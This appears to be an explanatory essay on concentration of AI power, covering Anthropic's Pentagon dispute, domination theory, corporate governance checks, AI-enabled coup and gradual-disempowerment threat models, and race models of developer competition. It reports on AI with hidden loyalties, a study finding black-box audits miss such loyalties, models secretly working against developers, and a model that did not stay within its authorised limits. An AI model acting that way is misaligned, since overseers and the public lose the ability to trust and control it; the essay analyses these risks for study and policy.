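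Anthropic's refusal did not give it a veto over the military. Hegseth told the company that the Department had "many other vendors to choose from", and that none of them had raised such concerns. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its two restrictions could have bound the whole Department unless the government compelled it to drop them. Switching suppliers still took time. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

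### Power that nobody misuses

Most of these decisions limited what the companies or their customers could do with dangerous technology. People may still have reason to object to a company's power even when the company uses it well.

The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can live as he likes, but only because his master allows it. Pettit concludes that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, at its own discretion, without having to respect the interests and opinions of the people affected. The kind master can do this, so he dominates the slave even if he never interferes.

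Applied to the single fair company imagined earlier, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are less free if someone can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A company that alone controls technology people can't do without is able to do this, for example by withdrawing it or changing what it will do.
3. Treating everyone well does not remove that ability.
4. The company therefore makes people less free even while it treats them well.

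Carney similarly said that nobody had done anything wrong in cutting off Anthropic's models, but that Canada should not accept the situation.

In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks who holds power, how they exercise it, and what they use it for. A good answer to one question does not settle the others. Someone might agree entirely with Anthropic's limit on surveillance and still object that a company's executives set it in private negotiations. A legislature could adopt the same limit after a public debate, and voters could replace the legislators.

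Bias is a wrong in how a system treats or portrays people. A woman rejected by a biased hiring model can point to men with similar records whom it accepted. If the model stops treating or portraying women worse, that complaint disappears. A complaint about domination concerns the difference in power between her and the company, so it remains even if the company treats everyone identically. The remedies also differ, because a developer can correct a biased output without outside help, but ending domination means giving somebody else the power to challenge the developer.

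The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a slave loses little freedom to a master who is almost certain never to interfere. Pettit answers that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master, which seems to describe dependence better than freedom. The dispute matters less for safety than for philosophy, because a company's restraint depends on its leaders, rivals and finances, all of which can change, as the fate of Anthropic's pledge to pause shows. Carter and Kramer therefore also have reason to worry about unchecked power, as long as the chance of misuse is real.

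Pettit's argument also doesn't make concentration a safety concern by itself, because domination can be wrong without causing any large harm. It is relevant to safety because the same checks that would end domination would let outsiders stop a dangerous decision.

How far the argument applies in 2026 depends on whether people can leave. Pettit has argued that workers who can easily find another employer are not at the mercy of their current one. Customers who can switch to a comparable model are in a similar position, at least while several companies stay close to the frontier. Switching does not protect people who never chose a supplier, and Hugging Face, for example, could not have escaped OpenAI's agents by buying another company's model.

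### Ordinary firms and cautious choices

Every firm makes some decisions alone. A supermarket doesn't ask the public before it stops selling kitchen knives, but its customers can easily buy them elsewhere. In industries where one firm's mistake can kill many strangers, somebody outside the firm usually shares the decision. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and Boeing needed the US aviation regulator's approval before airlines there could fly it again. OpenAI restarted its largest training run without such approval.

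Concentration only partly explains this difference. Aircraft manufacturing is also highly concentrated, and the approval is missing because no law requires it. Adding developers would not create such a law, and some writers argue that it would raise the chance that one of them takes a step the others refuse, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

A better reply is that many of the decisions were cautious. Withholding an effective hacking tool probably prevented some attacks, and Anthropic risked a lot of revenue over its two restrictions. These cases are evidence against the view that competition makes companies incapable of restraint. A rule that took such decisions away from companies might also have prevented some of the cautious ones.

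Some sensible, cautious decisions increase the concentration of AI capability. When a company keeps its best model from the public, it limits misuse by others, but it may also keep a capability that nobody else has. The public then depends more on that company's judgement.

### Boards and trusts

Companies also have internal checks on their leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a model's release. That power is substantial, but its use depends on directors being willing to resist the same pressures from employees and investors.

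Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the company's board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. This makes the trust more independent than an ordinary board committee. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Outside shareholders can press a company to explain itself, but they may be more interested in revenue than in a costly pause. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot outvote him.

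The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to strengthen these checks. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The committees may find real problems, but each will be part of the company it reviews.

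Governing Transformative AI warns that AI could weaken even these checks. Company leaders have needed boards and senior staff to carry out their decisions, but AI systems loyal to a leader could do this instead. In 2023, OpenAI's employees were able to help bring Altman back because the company could not function without them, and they could have used the same influence against him. They might lose that influence if AI could do their work. Internal checks are also limited because people outside the company don't choose its directors, and appointing better directors would not change that.

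### Governments as the check

On the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". Gupta, reporting for Mint, also quotes him as saying that governments hadn't acted on AI's risks because the public wasn't aware of them. He proposed no specific remedy in the reported remarks, but his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

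Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, a part-owner of OpenAI, wants governments to take the lead on AI. In an interview that The Economist published on 3 December 2026, he said history would be "stunned" by how much power Amodei, Altman and Musk have. According to the Hindustan Times, he argued that individual companies can no longer moderate the technology and told Congress to "get ready, get smart". Business Today reports that he called for strategic alignment with China. *Bill Gates'ten yapay zeka uyarısı* (Ekonomist) says he wants a strong legal framework and oversight in place before a crisis. *Bill Gates says tech executives are privately terrified of AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that in August he proposed taxes on some uses of AI and tighter testing of systems that could help bioterrorists. These measures would leave the companies privately owned but limit what they can decide alone.

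Governments already constrained the companies in 2026, through measures such as the supply chain designation and the June export directive. The designation also shows why government control can be dangerous, because the government used it against Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons than the law required. Lin found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the appeals court's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but 17 former national security officials who had served under both parties raised a similar concern. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*,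 they wrote that the ruling lets any administration punish companies that fall out of favour, and that developers may stop setting safeguards if they could lose government business by doing so.

The government's supporters also have a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that a military cannot plan properly when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this control creates for the military. Voters can also remove an administration whose military policy they dislike, but they don't choose who runs Anthropic.

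Pettit's theory applies to governments as well as companies, because he treats domination by the state as a danger alongside domination by private parties. Moving a decision from a company to a government reduces domination only if the people affected can control the government, through courts, legislators and elections. A state that escaped those controls could do more damage than a company, since it also has police and an army. Congress could settle the two disputed uses by passing a law on military AI and domestic surveillance, which courts could enforce against either Hegseth or Amodei.

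## How a lead in AI could become lasting political power

Courts and elections can restrain powerful people only while enough others carry out what judges and voters decide. In March 1920, troops supporting Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin and drove out the German government. Civil servants refused to work for him, and trade unions called a general strike. Kapp couldn't run the country without clerks and railway workers, and he gave up within days.

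AI might one day do the work of clerks, railway workers and soldiers. Whoever controlled it would then need much less cooperation from everyone else.

### Power without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields that matter for political control, such as strategy, weapons development and public administration. No such system existed when they wrote, and none exists now, because it would also have to control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They see three ways such AI could free a small group from needing helpers.

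An institution could replace its staff with AI that obeys its leader. People sometimes refuse orders they consider illegal or cruel, which limits what leaders can do, but AI might carry out those orders. A leader could ask for obedient systems without planning a coup. For example, a president could reasonably argue that an army's AI systems should obey the commander-in-chief. If the designers don't decide what the systems should do when an order is illegal, the president may end up with more power than anyone intended.

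AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users or the public while covertly promoting one person's interests. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies best placed to arrange this because they control how the models are made.

Finally, a few people could have the best AI to themselves. Rising costs may leave fewer frontier developers. Within each company, fewer people may have access as models become more dangerous and as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use them. Much of this narrowing would look responsible. When OpenAI restricted Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, it made misuse by strangers less likely. But if a company restricted access for everyone except its chief executive, the chief executive could still misuse the model.

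These conditions also make one another more likely. For example, if a company's leaders have much better AI than its auditors do, the auditors will have more trouble finding a hidden loyalty.

The argument applies even if several companies are at the frontier, although Forethought thinks the risk would be significantly higher with only one. It also applies if developers keep control of their AI, because a model that faithfully does what one person wants is what that person would need to rule alone. Researchers could solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, without settling whose goals those should be.

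### Why such power might last

Dictators have usually lost power because workers went on strike, generals changed sides, a foreign army invaded, or the dictator died and the successors quarrelled. 80,000 Hours and Governing Transformative AI argue that AI could weaken each of these checks. A strike has little force if machines do the work, and an automated army has no generals who could change sides. No foreign rival could threaten a country far enough ahead in AI. AI systems could also keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator dies.

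Dependence could have a similar effect even without a dictator. If a society can't function without one company's systems and no alternatives remain, nobody can punish the company by leaving.

Governing Transformative AI defines extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours has a similar threshold, at which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in a single country would not by itself meet either definition, though it could be a step towards a situation that does.

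Both thresholds are much higher than the threshold for a safety concern, which requires only that large harm becomes more likely or harder to correct. A ten-year dictatorship would easily meet that lower threshold.

### Two routes without a plot

People could lose control without anyone planning to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Replacing people with AI in these roles may make sense for each organisation, and those that refuse may lose to competitors. As more people are replaced, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people want. Losing control in one area would also make it harder to regain in others, for instance if companies that no longer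 need workers use their wealth to influence the state.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. Some political scientists argue that rulers who get their revenue from oil rather than taxes become less accountable to citizens, and Forethought suggests that revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. Researchers dispute how strong this "resource curse" is, and Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive the loss of one incentive for governments to answer to citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove most of those incentives at once.

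Separate harms could also combine. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines three claims: that AI will do several kinds of harm, that these will interact, and that the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. By interaction he means that the harms together are much greater than the sum of what each would do alone:

harm (A and B together) > harm (A alone) + harm (B alone)

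Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100 people and a wave of false medical advice would kill another 100. If both happened at once and the hospitals couldn't reach patients to correct the advice, 500 people might die instead of 200.

Bales gives four reasons to expect such interactions, all concerning society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Frequent emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 exhausted British hospitals. Rich people protected from the damage by their money would have less reason to help, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. A society weakened in these ways might fail to stop a few people, companies or countries from accumulating power. It might also hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody was in control.

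Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go badly, and claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to study. He acknowledges that harms can offset one another, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation. Events in 2026 partly fit that possibility. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, California sued the company, and two developers promised to admit outside evaluators.

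Neither of these slower routes starts from concentrated capability. Bales assumes that no single actor dominates, and gradual disempowerment could happen with a thousand competing AI companies, perhaps faster than with three. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes an intermediate case, in which a government comes to depend on highly advanced AI for critical operations and whoever controls the AI gains power over the state without intending to. Concentrated capability is therefore a major cause of the deliberate route and of this intermediate one, but not of every way AI could concentrate power.

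### What the routes need

80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but below a takeover by AI systems themselves. It considers some of the mechanisms fairly likely, but is less sure of its specific arguments that the result would be extremely harmful. It calls those arguments "more brittle" than the intuition that a handful of people shouldn't decide everyone's future. It knows of only a few dozen people who work on the problem, but still advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire, for example by giving ambitious people the idea of seizing power.

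Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours article and co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the article is not an independent second opinion. Bales and *Governing Transformative AI* both thank her for her help. In a field this small, agreement between sources is weak evidence, and examining their premises is more useful.

| Premise | Deliberate seizure | Gradual disempowerment | Polycrisis | Evidence in late 2026 |
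|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small group gains a large and lasting lead in AI | Makes it much easier | Not needed | Not needed at first | Weak for released models, unknown for unreleased ones |
| AI replaces people whose refusal matters | Needed | Needed | Makes it worse | Early signs in AI research, little elsewhere |
| Courts, rivals and voters fail to correct the problem | Needed | Needed | Needed | Mixed |
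| Somebody tries to seize power | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Strong, from the history of coups |
| Separate harms make each other worse | Not needed | Plays a part | Needed | Plausible but hardly measured |

### A large and lasting lead

As the example of two companies four months apart showed, faster progress can widen a gap in capability without changing the gap in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the gap in capability keeps widening if progress is super-exponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Take a simple curve on which capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some limit. If the leader has *m* months left and the follower is *L* months behind, then:

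leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = (*m* + *L*) ÷ *m*

If the follower lags by four months, the leader has 1.1 times the follower's capability 40 months before the curve reaches its limit, twice as much four months before, and five times as much one month before. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. No real technology could follow this curve all the way, because capability would become infinite at the limit, so the size of the lead depends heavily on how soon growth slows.

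To make the advantage permanent, the leader has to use its four months to take something the follower can't get later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests rare minerals, semiconductor materials, or exclusive rights to good sites for power generation.

AI may not speed up AI research by much. 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback could fade, in which case no developer could keep a big lead. In 2025 Forethought expected the number of frontier developers to shrink, but several companies still release models only months behind the best. Economic dominance also looks remote. 80,000 Hours estimates that to outgrow the rest of the world, an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, forgo gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. No company today has revenue equal to 1% of world output.

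Besides the company's lead over other companies, an executive could have an important lead over its staff, its board and the government simply because none of them knew what the newest model could do. Outsiders have no good way to measure that gap in knowledge, so this premise remains largely untested.

### The people whose refusal matters

A group could stop depending on other people's cooperation without automating every job. To succeed where Kapp failed, it would need AI that could keep essential services and the government running while its opponents refused to work.

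AI is nowhere near this in most of the economy. According to Barr, it had displaced relatively few workers by November 2026. Automation has gone further at AI developers. Anthropic reported that by August, Claude led about a quarter of its AI research under human supervision. Automating this work first is sensitive because employees of an AI company can refuse to build something, warn people outside or, as at OpenAI in 2023, threaten to leave.

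Forecasts of full automation vary widely. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It did not reach even odds for the automation of all occupations until 2116. The gap may be due to how the questions were worded, but respondents may also have expected people to keep some jobs long after machines could do them. The jobs a society is most reluctant to automate could include those of judges and army officers.

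Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about replacing soldiers with AI, but fears that a war, or the threat of one, would push them to deploy AI systems before anyone had decided whom the systems should obey.

It may also be hard to make AI models reliably obedient. Would-be rulers who suspected that a model had goals of its own would take a great risk by depending on it, and 80,000 Hours counts this among the reasons power might stay dispersed. This protection lasts only until developers solve the problem or leaders convince themselves that it is solved. A ruler who was wrong about this could still take power for a while before losing it to the AI.

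### Courts, rivals and voters

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. In their view, anyone who predicts either outcome must also explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. They apply the same standard to delegating decisions to AI, because people who delegate may keep the right to overrule or replace it. They also note that a society's failure to recover within a limited period doesn't prove that it never will.

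History has many examples of rulers who did terrible things once nobody could stop them. 80,000 Hours is not convinced by some people's arguments that AI would change this: that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress anyone, and that AI might make everybody rich. Rulers who needed nobody would face no consequences if they stopped being generous, and on Pettit's account even their well-treated subjects would be unfree.

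The second demand, to explain why correction fails, is harder to meet. The arguments about strikes, deserting generals and succession are reasons correction could fail, but they concern AI systems that nobody has built. In 2026, correction was slow and incomplete, but it happened. A court blocked one of the government's measures against Anthropic, voters elected legislators who had written state AI laws, and rivals caught up with new models within months.

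All of this happened while people still did nearly all the work of government, so it is poor evidence about what would happen after widespread automation. If AI changed society very quickly, elections every few years might also come too late. But most people who are powerful today would lose much if one small group took control, and they will probably resist as long as they can see what is happening. Permanent disempowerment is therefore the least well supported part of the argument. The safety concern does not depend on it, because harm that takes decades to correct is bad enough.

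### Companies or states

A sceptic could accept these premises and still think governments are likelier culprits than companies. States already have armies, police and the legal authority to give orders. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used or threatened force. It lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies among those most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

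Amodei gave a similar ranking in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He listed those he feared might use AI to seize power and put AI companies last, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other autocracies with large data centres. He admitted that including them was awkward for the head of an AI company. He included them because they control data centres and frontier models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach many millions of people every day, whom they could try to manipulate. He thought they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He has an obvious interest in ranking companies below governments, but he also wrote that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

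The sceptic is probably right about who has the means today. But concentration in companies can also help a government that wants to seize power, because three developers are easier to take over than 1,000. In June, Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a single directive. Governing Transformative AI calls the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War "a warning shot" for how these risks will arise.

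Remedies aimed at companies can therefore increase the danger from governments. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Forethought advises governments not to merge frontier AI development into one central project unless other dangers make it necessary.

### The perfectly fair model again

None of the premises in the table requires AI to be biased against a social group. If the single company imagined earlier sold its perfectly fair model to an army, the model could obey one general without question while treating people of every race, sex and religion alike. Gradual disempowerment could also happen with fair models, since people lose influence when a machine replaces them, whether or not the machine is biased.

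80,000 Hours warns of "biased AI advisors", but it means advice that subtly favours the company that built the AI. One example would be a chatbot that played down the case for breaking up its maker. If "bias" covered all such favouritism, it would include hidden loyalties, and a fair model couldn't have any. Exclusive access to a fair model would still be dangerous, because it would give the one group that could use it an advantage over everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki also include cases in which the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend.

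Bias can still contribute to this process. If automated systems repeatedly refuse people jobs or loans, those people might lose trust in the institutions that use the systems, adding to the unrest that Bales describes. Concentrated power can also lead to bias, because rulers who had escaped every check could persecute a minority and do far more harm than any hiring model could. The Khmer Rouge, 80,000 Hours' example of unchecked power, killed about a quarter of all Cambodians and singled out ethnic minorities such as the Cham.

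### Rules, audits and who can remove them

Forethought proposes rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and arrangements that give several parties enough information and capability to check one another. For example, armies could develop their systems with AI from several independent companies and make sure no single person commands enough machines to stage a coup.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains such a rule. The rule can be hard to apply. In a constitutional crisis, two officials may each claim lawful authority, and a model may not know enough to decide between them. Some steps towards a seizure of power also look like ordinary lobbying. Developers also cannot yet rely on models to respect even simpler limits. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1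 Astra did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested audits for hidden loyalties in small open-weight models. Audits without access to the models' internals detected little, while checks of the training data did better. Frontier models may differ, but the result supports Forethought's recommendation that auditors see a model's internals, its training data and the code used to train it.

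The tasks announced for OpenAI's four assessors do not include looking for models loyal to the company's own leaders. Apollo Research's task concerns models that secretly work against their developers, which is a different problem, though some of the same methods might help with both.

A leader determined to take power could first try to remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks safeguards would still help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and safeguards make such opportunities rarer. Removing some safeguards also requires another party's consent. For example, a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own.

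The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War weakens this last argument. The Department could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could exclude the company and buy from others that had raised no objection. A restriction in one company's contract therefore protects the public only if the other suppliers insist on it too, or if a law binds all of them. Forethought thinks even powerful people have reason to support such protections now, because none of them can yet be sure who will later be able to seize power.

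## Whether more companies would make AI safer

If many companies could build frontier models, no single company would be well placed to seize power or dictate terms to a government. But more companies would be able to cause a disaster, and competition might make each of them less careful. For these reasons some writers on AI safety want fewer frontier developers, and a few want only one.

### A race in which caution costs speed

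*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) expresses the worry about competition as a mathematical model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.

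After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose 0.8, its AI succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

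μ is how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little safety. If μ is 10, even a team that abandons all precautions gains only one point, which rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

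- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε. This costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if that number is above 1. Therefore:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*, and 0 otherwise

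With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the risk of disaster is 60%. A team with four rivals rarely wins, so its own recklessness rarely leads to disaster, yet cutting safety improves its chances of winning as much as it would against one rival.

The number of teams appears in this formula only multiplied by enmity, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Under these assumptions, companies might therefore reduce the risk as much by learning to trust each other as by merging.

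The results change when teams know more. If each knows its own capability, weak teams cut safety most, because they have most to make up. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. For *e* = 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
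|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams lowers the danger in only one of these cases, when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a team takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. The table also shows that the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. This is a reason against having developers publish more about what their models can do, although Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent trust.

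These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model with one race, one winner, no government, and teams that know exactly how to make their AI safe. A lone team in the model takes full precautions because it has nobody to beat, but a real monopolist could still rush to please its investors or cause a disaster by mistake. Frontier developers in 2026 also don't compete for a single prize, because the lead changes often and the runners-up earn billions. The model would fit better if AI began to speed up AI research so much that being first decided the outcome.

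### When one mistake is enough

Having more developers can also increase the danger even when nobody is racing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Suppose several developers could release a model that would in fact do more harm than good. Each has to estimate the consequences, and some will be too optimistic. The most optimistic developer releases the model, whatever the others think. Similarly, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to introduce them. He thought a few would do little harm.

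If each of *n* developers wrongly decides to release with probability *p*, and they err independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases the model is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, one developer gives a 5% chance of a harmful release, three give 14% and twenty give 64%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that developers judge independently. If all twenty relied on the same evaluation and always reached the same verdict, the chance that at least one makes the mistake would be 5%, the same as for a single developer. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 35%. Real developers are somewhere in between. They run similar tests, and their models make many of the same errors, but their leaders differ in how much risk they will accept. Shared judgement also makes it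 more likely that every developer makes the mistake. With three developers, that chance is 1 in 8,000 if they judge independently and 1 in 20 if they always reach the same verdict.

Each developer's chance of error, *p*, would also change as companies entered the market. A race would raise it, and criticism from rivals could lower it. For three developers to be as safe as one with a 5% chance of error, each would need a chance of about 1.7%. With twenty developers, each would need about 0.26%. Scrutiny by competitors might bring the chance down to 1.7%, but 0.26% seems far-fetched.

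Merging companies is only one way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each act alone share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a law or a vote. If three developers each err 5% of the time and release a model only when at least two of them approve, the chance of a harmful release is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single developer deciding alone. This again assumes that their errors are independent. In a precedent from biology, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA and kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the next year.

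A vote among developers would leave out most of the people affected. It would also exclude anyone who never built the technology because they thought it too dangerous, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that this could bias the result towards going ahead.

The main objection to this argument is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear whether the world would have been better off if such people had always conformed, though they answer that people may remember the successes better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. The objection is persuasive when an employee reveals a company's faults, but much weaker when someone releases a dangerous model, especially one that can't be withdrawn.

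### What a single developer loses

Extra developers also provide backups. If two companies' safety methods each have a 30% chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance that both fail is 9%. Adding developers therefore raises both the chance that at least one fails and the chance that at least one succeeds. The higher chance of a success matters more when society can survive the first failure and switch to another developer. A hospital whose diagnostic model turns out to be faulty benefits from having another supplier, but if the first failure is an engineered pandemic, a better model from another company comes too late.

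Competitors may also watch each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. Companies have reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. A monopolist would have no rival to test its models, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty in them.

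Amodei describes such a race in his November 2026 essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the tactic but objects to the broader strategy, arguing that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and could set a good example from second place. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. It concerns practices that job applicants can see, and competition may do less for safeguards that few outsiders can judge.

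A single project could try to imitate some of this variety. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should run such a project, but proposes how to make it safer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. She would give each approach to alignment its own team, let staff dissent anonymously through a representative, and have Congress authorise an expert board to stop the training of new models. Separate teams would keep the project from relying on one method, but they would all work for the same leadership, which could more easily close a team whose findings it disliked than a company could close a rival's laboratory.

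### Merging the projects

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training in one public-private partnership, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield thinks the partnership could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or single states. If it cut four equal projects to one, the chance of a harmful release in the simple example above would fall from about 19% to 5%, while the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 2,500 to its maximum of 10,000.

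The plan works only if frontier training continues to need enormous data centres. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, so governments could deny chips to anyone who trained a model outside the agreed rules. If someone found a way to train frontier models cheaply, or across many small sites, there would be no guarantee that a central project was the only one.

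Forethought's 2024 analysis compares a single Western AI project with several in more detail, and finds that the advantages of a single project are smaller than they look. Western companies would stop racing each other, but China might respond by speeding up and centralising its own work. The West could pool its chips and build a bigger lead, which would give it time to pause, but pausing might be politically impossible for a project created to beat China. There would be fewer systems for thieves to attack, but stealing from the single project would be much more valuable.

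The effect on power is clearer. The project would have more resources than any company has now, closer ties to the government and no competitive reason to sell its best models. Its founders could require it to serve outside customers and submit to checks, but a government could reverse those requirements, whereas a company that ignores its customers loses them to competitors. Forethought is very unsure, but concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and doubts that the danger of AI escaping human control outweighs this. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks that chance is 50% could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

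Another Forethought piece, *An international project to develop AGI*, tentatively favours a single project if many countries run it, but lists concentration of power among its main doubts. This position can be reconciled with the 2024 analysis, because both depend on who controls the project. According to the 2024 analysis, the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement will probably matter more than the number of projects. It suggests, for example, that a central project could be limited to training and testing base models, which competing companies would then adapt and sell. Alternatively, several companies could keep their own projects but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

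### Slowing down together

That last design would keep several developers while removing their freedom to race. Amodei argued for something similar in his September essay, writing that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He thought the most effective way to slow it is "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", because this also covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted a US antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate, and that there was nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

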